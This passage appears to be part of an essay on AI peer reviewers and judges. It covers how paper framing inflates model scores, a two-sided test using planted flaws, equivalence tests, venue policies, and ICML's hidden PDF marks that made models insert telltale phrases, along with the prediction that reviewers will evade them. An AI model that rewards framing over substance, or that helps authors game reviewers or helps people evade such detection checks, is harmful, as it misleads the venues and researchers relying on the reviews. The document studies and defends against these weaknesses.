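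Instructions that change how a model reaches its verdict may do more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested several such instructions on models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points. Combining this with a scoring rubric and a second run with the answers swapped raised it by 11.5 points. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant.

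These models are now old, and better agreement with people doesn't show that a judge has stopped responding to style. In a small sample of answers with the same content, four of the five judges, before any correction, preferred the versions with headings and other formatting 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred them 57% of the time.

Secrecy makes it harder for authors to practise on the exact reviewer. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, choosing randomly between three versions of the judge's instructions reduced the gain for stylistic changes from 3.11 points to 1.77, which is useful but leaves more than half of the gain. Hiding the model may help more if its preferences are unusual, since changes that worked on one chatbot judge often failed on another.

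For papers, the limited evidence suggests that more of the gain carries over to a secret reviewer. If a framing adds one point to a public reviewer's score and 60% of this transfers, it still adds 0.6 points to a secret reviewer's score. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that shared preferences between models give authors useful feedback even when the real model and instructions are hidden. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the reviewer for faults. Keeping a few details private is sensible, but a venue shouldn't depend on secrecy.

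Using several similar reviewers reduces noise but does not remove the mistakes they share. If the phrase "across domains" adds 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points to the scores from three models, it adds 1.0 point to their average. Running one model repeatedly has the same limitation. Soumik tried a majority vote over three runs of the same model, and none of the study's significant gains came from it.

Using several models as judges works better if they respond to framing in different ways. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, some judges rewarded formatting that others penalised, so averaging their scores would cancel part of the effect. But nearly all of them favoured longer answers, and averaging would not cancel that. Wang and colleagues also describe a study of 82 papers from *Nature* journals in which AI reviews overlapped far more than human reviews did. Adding a human expert, or a program that runs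 the code, would probably protect a venue better than adding another language model that reads the same PDF.

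## Testing AI reviewers and limiting their role

A venue can't know in advance whether any of these designs will work, so it should test the finished system before relying on it to review papers. Baumann and colleagues treat resistance to gaming as a necessary condition for automating review, as do Yang and colleagues, for whom it means that scores shouldn't systematically rise when only the presentation changes. That condition isn't sufficient, because a program that gave every paper a 5 would meet it. The venue should therefore also insert real flaws into papers and check that their scores fall.

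### A two-sided test

The test needs three versions of each paper: the original (x), a presentation-only revision (x′) and a flawed version (x⁻) that reads as well as the original. For the sensor paper, the flawed version could be the one described earlier, with tuning and testing on the same readings. Let f be the average of several reviews of one version. Averaging over all the papers in the test gives

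- Presentation effect (mean shift) = average of f(x′) − f(x)
- Flaw effect = average of f(x) − f(x⁻)
- Ratio = presentation effect / flaw effect

Changes in individual scores can cancel out in the mean. If half the papers gain a point and the other half lose one, the mean shift is zero, yet many papers may cross the acceptance threshold. Testers should also report the share of decisions that the revision reverses. Some decisions will reverse by chance, so testers need to have the AI reviewer assess the unedited originals twice for comparison.

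The table shows results for three imaginary AI reviewers, each tested on 200 papers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Framing-sensitive | Constant | Evidence-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, original | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Average score, presentation-only revision | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Average score, flawed version | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Presentation effect | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Flaw effect | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
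| Ratio | 3.0 | Undefined | 0.08 |
| Decisions reversed by the revision | 21% | 0% | 7% |
| Decisions reversed by a second review of the original | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The constant reviewer is the least affected by presentation, but it is useless because it gives every paper the same score. With the framing-sensitive reviewer, better framing raises the score three times as much as a serious flaw lowers it. If the two effects add up, a flawed paper with better framing would average 5.6, above the sound original's 5.2. With the evidence-sensitive reviewer, the same flawed paper would average 4.0, below the original's 5.1. Testers could check this directly by including a version with both the flaw and the better framing.

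"Nearly constant" needs a definition, because a small test can easily miss a real change. In an equivalence test, researchers set a limit in advance and check whether the data rule out a larger average shift. Suppose the limit is 0.2 points and the evidence-sensitive reviewer's score changes have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 200 papers, the 90% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the reviewer passes. With 50 papers, it would run from −0.09 to 0.29. The shift would not be statistically significant, but the reviewer would still fail because the true shift could be above 0.2.

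*Judging a Review by its Cover*, a study from the 2026 Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM), uses an equivalence test of this kind. It sets the limit at a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes, so noisier measures get a wider limit. A venue would do better to set the limit in points, based on how large a score change would affect its decisions.

The ratio also depends on which flaws the testers choose. Almost any reviewer would score well on blatant errors, so the test should include missing controls and unsupported conclusions as well as wrong numbers.

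Recent models may be good at finding some kinds of flaw. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 language models three reports of clinical trials containing deliberate errors in method. For a study published in 2008, 607 human reviewers had assessed the same reports. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half. The human reviewers found 27%, but nobody asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one serious enough to justify rejection.

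These results are much better than the earlier ones on faulty reasoning, though these errors may have been easier to spot. They also cover only part of the test, because a model could find nearly every planted error and still score a paper higher for claiming to work "across domains".

### Fresh reviews and repeated testing

The reviews that guided the search for a revision shouldn't count in the result, because the search may have selected a version that scored well by chance. Once the search is over, testers should get new reviews of every version, including the original.

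If an AI reviewer passes the test, the result applies only to the kinds of revision tested. Authors will keep looking for other kinds that work, and changing the model or its instructions can create new weaknesses. A venue should therefore repeat the test before each reviewing round and whenever it changes the system.

Repeating the test on the same papers would gradually make it less useful, since new models may have seen them in training. Yang and colleagues' dataset partly solves this. An automatic process collects recent unpublished preprints, so testers can rebuild the set with papers that are new to the model. They also need new revisions, made by a system that can query the current reviewer at least as often as a determined author could. If developers train on the old revisions, their reviewer may learn to ignore only those edits. Keeping some revisions private would help.

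### AI judges of review quality

A venue might instead have another language model judge the quality of the AI reviewer's reviews. This takes less work than planting flaws, but the judge may itself favour polished writing. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tested for this using 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and 4,044 rewrites that kept each review's judgements but changed its wording. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs of originals and rewrites, and in 94% of their answers they said that both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

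The study used GPT-5-mini as the judge to apply 29 published measures of review quality, all meant to assess substance. Scores changed significantly on 23, and only seven passed the equivalence test. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same classification for 24 of the 29.

Polishing the reviews didn't always raise their scores. The rewrites gained 0.38 points for comprehensiveness on a five-point scale but lost 1.19 points for analytical depth on a ten-point scale from a different set of measures. That set compares each review with a human-written one, which may have contributed to the drop. The measures that passed mostly concerned specific content, such as the number of actionable insights. The study treats six rewrites of the same review as separate cases, which probably makes some of the changes look more certain than they are, but many of the changes are too large for this to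 matter much.

### The case that AI reviews are better

The strongest claim for AI reviewing comes from King and Worthington, who say AI reviews are now better than excellent human ones by every measure they could construct. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard review service, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, and GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the human ones. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. According to Times Higher Education, they also averaged higher ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods and theory.

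Musgrave objects that the judges didn't see the papers, so they may have preferred the form of the AI reviews to their substance. The CIKM study makes this a reasonable worry about the AI judge. Musgrave also says that the study had no placebo test for a preference for AI writing, but this seems wrong, because King and Worthington describe rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style to test for one. They also separately checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. There is less evidence from human judges, since the former editors' 87% preference for the AI reviews probably means 26 of 30 judgements.

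Other comparisons are less one-sided. Carnegie Mellon University reports that GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington themselves cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

Even if their result is right, it doesn't show whether AI reviewers resist gaming. The researchers whose papers were reviewed wrote them for human readers and had no reason to tailor them to Claude. The study also compared the quality of written comments, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. A reviewer could write excellent comments on ordinary drafts and still give inflated scores to papers revised to please it. King and Worthington say they didn't measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing,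 and gaming would be one of those consequences.

Their study therefore supports using AI to give authors feedback much more than it supports using AI scores to choose papers.

### Roles and the damage an inflated review can do

| Role | What an inflated review can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to authors | Persuade them that a weak paper is ready | Other people still judge the paper |
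| Error checks | Make a paper with an undetected error look sound | A person can verify each reported error and check for others |
| Advice to editors and reviewers | Make them more favourable to the paper | They can form their own view first |
| Triage | Take an expert's time and keep a better paper from reaching one | Experts can read a sample of the rejected papers |
| Decisions | Get a weak paper accepted in place of a better one | Very little before publication |

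Giving authors feedback is the safest role for AI reviewers, though it also lets authors practise writing for them. This probably adds little risk, since authors can already consult public models. In 2026, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is testing AI reviews that only authors see, after they have replied to the human reviewers. In Dudík's survey, 31.7% of 1,457 respondents wanted ICML to try automated reviews as an optional service for authors, 22.2% wanted them for all submissions, and 29.9% wanted none.

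Error checks are also fairly safe, because persuasive writing has less influence on a list of possible errors than on an overall score. After comparing several AI reviewers, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing one to assess soundness. But checks can still change what authors work on. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even tools that only show human reviewers which checks a paper passed will encourage more of the kind of work that passes. Authors may put less effort into better theory or exploratory research, which the checks don't reward.

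*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) suggests that reviewers form their own assessment before seeing any AI feedback, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. It finds that AI reviews cover more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than a single human review does, but that this advantage largely disappears after accounting for the length of the reviews. AI advice may therefore be most useful as a list of things the reviewer might have missed.

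Triage is a bigger role than it looks because nobody reads the papers it removes, even though a person makes the final decision on the rest. If experts had read a random tenth of the 174 papers that the AI scores removed at Agents4Science, the organisers would have had a rough idea of how many good ones they were losing.

Using AI reviewers for acceptance decisions requires the most evidence, and nobody appears to have run both halves of the test on an AI reviewer with papers revised to beat it.

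### AI assistance and human decisions

Leaving decisions to people helps less if AI-assisted reviews sway them. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) examined this at ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The study matched papers instead of assigning reviews at random, so other differences between the papers could explain part of the gap.

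Dudík's randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found that barring reviewers from using AI had almost no effect on acceptance rates or scores. Among papers whose authors allowed reviewers limited AI assistance, the organisers randomly moved 10% to reviewers who had to work without it. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for those papers and 26.5% for the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

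These results are compatible. For the effect of allowing assistance on the acceptance rate, a rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. An effect of about five points on borderline papers alone could produce an overall change within that range.

The experiment also compared policies rather than reviews with and without AI. In a second comparison, with randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram labelled 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The difference is 12.8 percentage points, so the policy changed AI use in only about one review in eight. The average difference in scores was 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. If the policy affected scores only through the AI use that Pangram detects, dividing the upper limit by 0.128 gives about 0.55, so AI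 use could still raise a review's score by up to about half a point.

An average effect near zero also doesn't rule out gaming. The permissive policy told reviewers not to let a model judge the paper, and most authors presumably hadn't optimised their papers for a model. AI-assisted reviewers could be no more generous than other reviewers overall but still be easier to impress with a paper written for the model they use. Testing this would require randomly assigning how papers are framed as well as which policy reviewers follow.

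### What the rules allow

Dudík compares the rules that conferences and journals set for reviewers in 2025 and 2026, which fall into four broad groups.

| What reviewers may do with language models | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ICML 2025; CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) |
| Improve their wording | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Also get help with concepts or background | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
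| No specific use ruled out, but they must disclose use and answer for the review | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language modelling) |

ICML's *LLM Policy* describes two policies for reviewing at ICML 2026. The conservative policy prohibits any use of language models. The permissive policy allows reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to ask it to assess the paper's quality, identify strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper, and did so for 29.4% of main-track submissions.

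Authors have more freedom than reviewers to use AI. ICML's 2026 call for papers allows them to use language models to help with writing and research. ICLR requires authors to disclose AI use and rejects papers for extensive undisclosed use. Whether or not they use AI, authors must not make false or misleading claims or misrepresent results.

Baumann and colleagues say that authors can rewrite a paper to raise its AI score without breaking any current policy. This is right if the new version is accurate. ICLR's rule would in principle cover the sensor paper's "across domains" claim, but someone would have to notice the claim and decide that it was misleading, and AI reviewers struggle with that judgement. Disclosing AI use doesn't help much, because an author who used a model to correct grammar could make the same statement as one who used it to find the highest-scoring framing.

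### Enforcing limits at ICML

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of their authors had used language models to review other papers after agreeing not to. They were "reciprocal reviewers", who have to review because they have submitted papers. The organisers had marked each PDF so that a model given the file would tend to include two telltale phrases in its review. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among about 53,000 reviews at roughly 1 in 10,000.

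That is strong evidence against the people they caught, but weak evidence about everyone else. The check flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. A far larger share of reviewers later admitted in the survey to using a model, even though the survey excluded those already caught. Someone who pasted in a few paragraphs or asked about a concept would probably have escaped detection.

The permissive policy was also hard to enforce. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers assigned to it reported at least one prohibited use. For example, 24.2% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. These are the uses most likely to let a paper's framing influence the review through the model. Reviewers commonly blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what the policy allowed.

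In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, Recht calls the whole exercise absurd and predicts that reviewers will check for the marks next year before uploading a paper. This is plausible, and would be another example of Goodhart's law, since the marks were most informative when few reviewers expected them. But the ban still had a useful effect. Among reviewers assigned at random, it raised the share of reviews that Pangram labelled human-written by about 13 percentage points.

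A venue can keep AI scores out of its own procedures, but it can't reliably stop reviewers from using them. It should therefore run the two-sided test on the public models its reviewers are likely to use, as well as on any system of its own. At ICML, ChatGPT accounted for 53.1% of the tools reviewers named, followed by Claude at 22.6% and Gemini at 15.3%.
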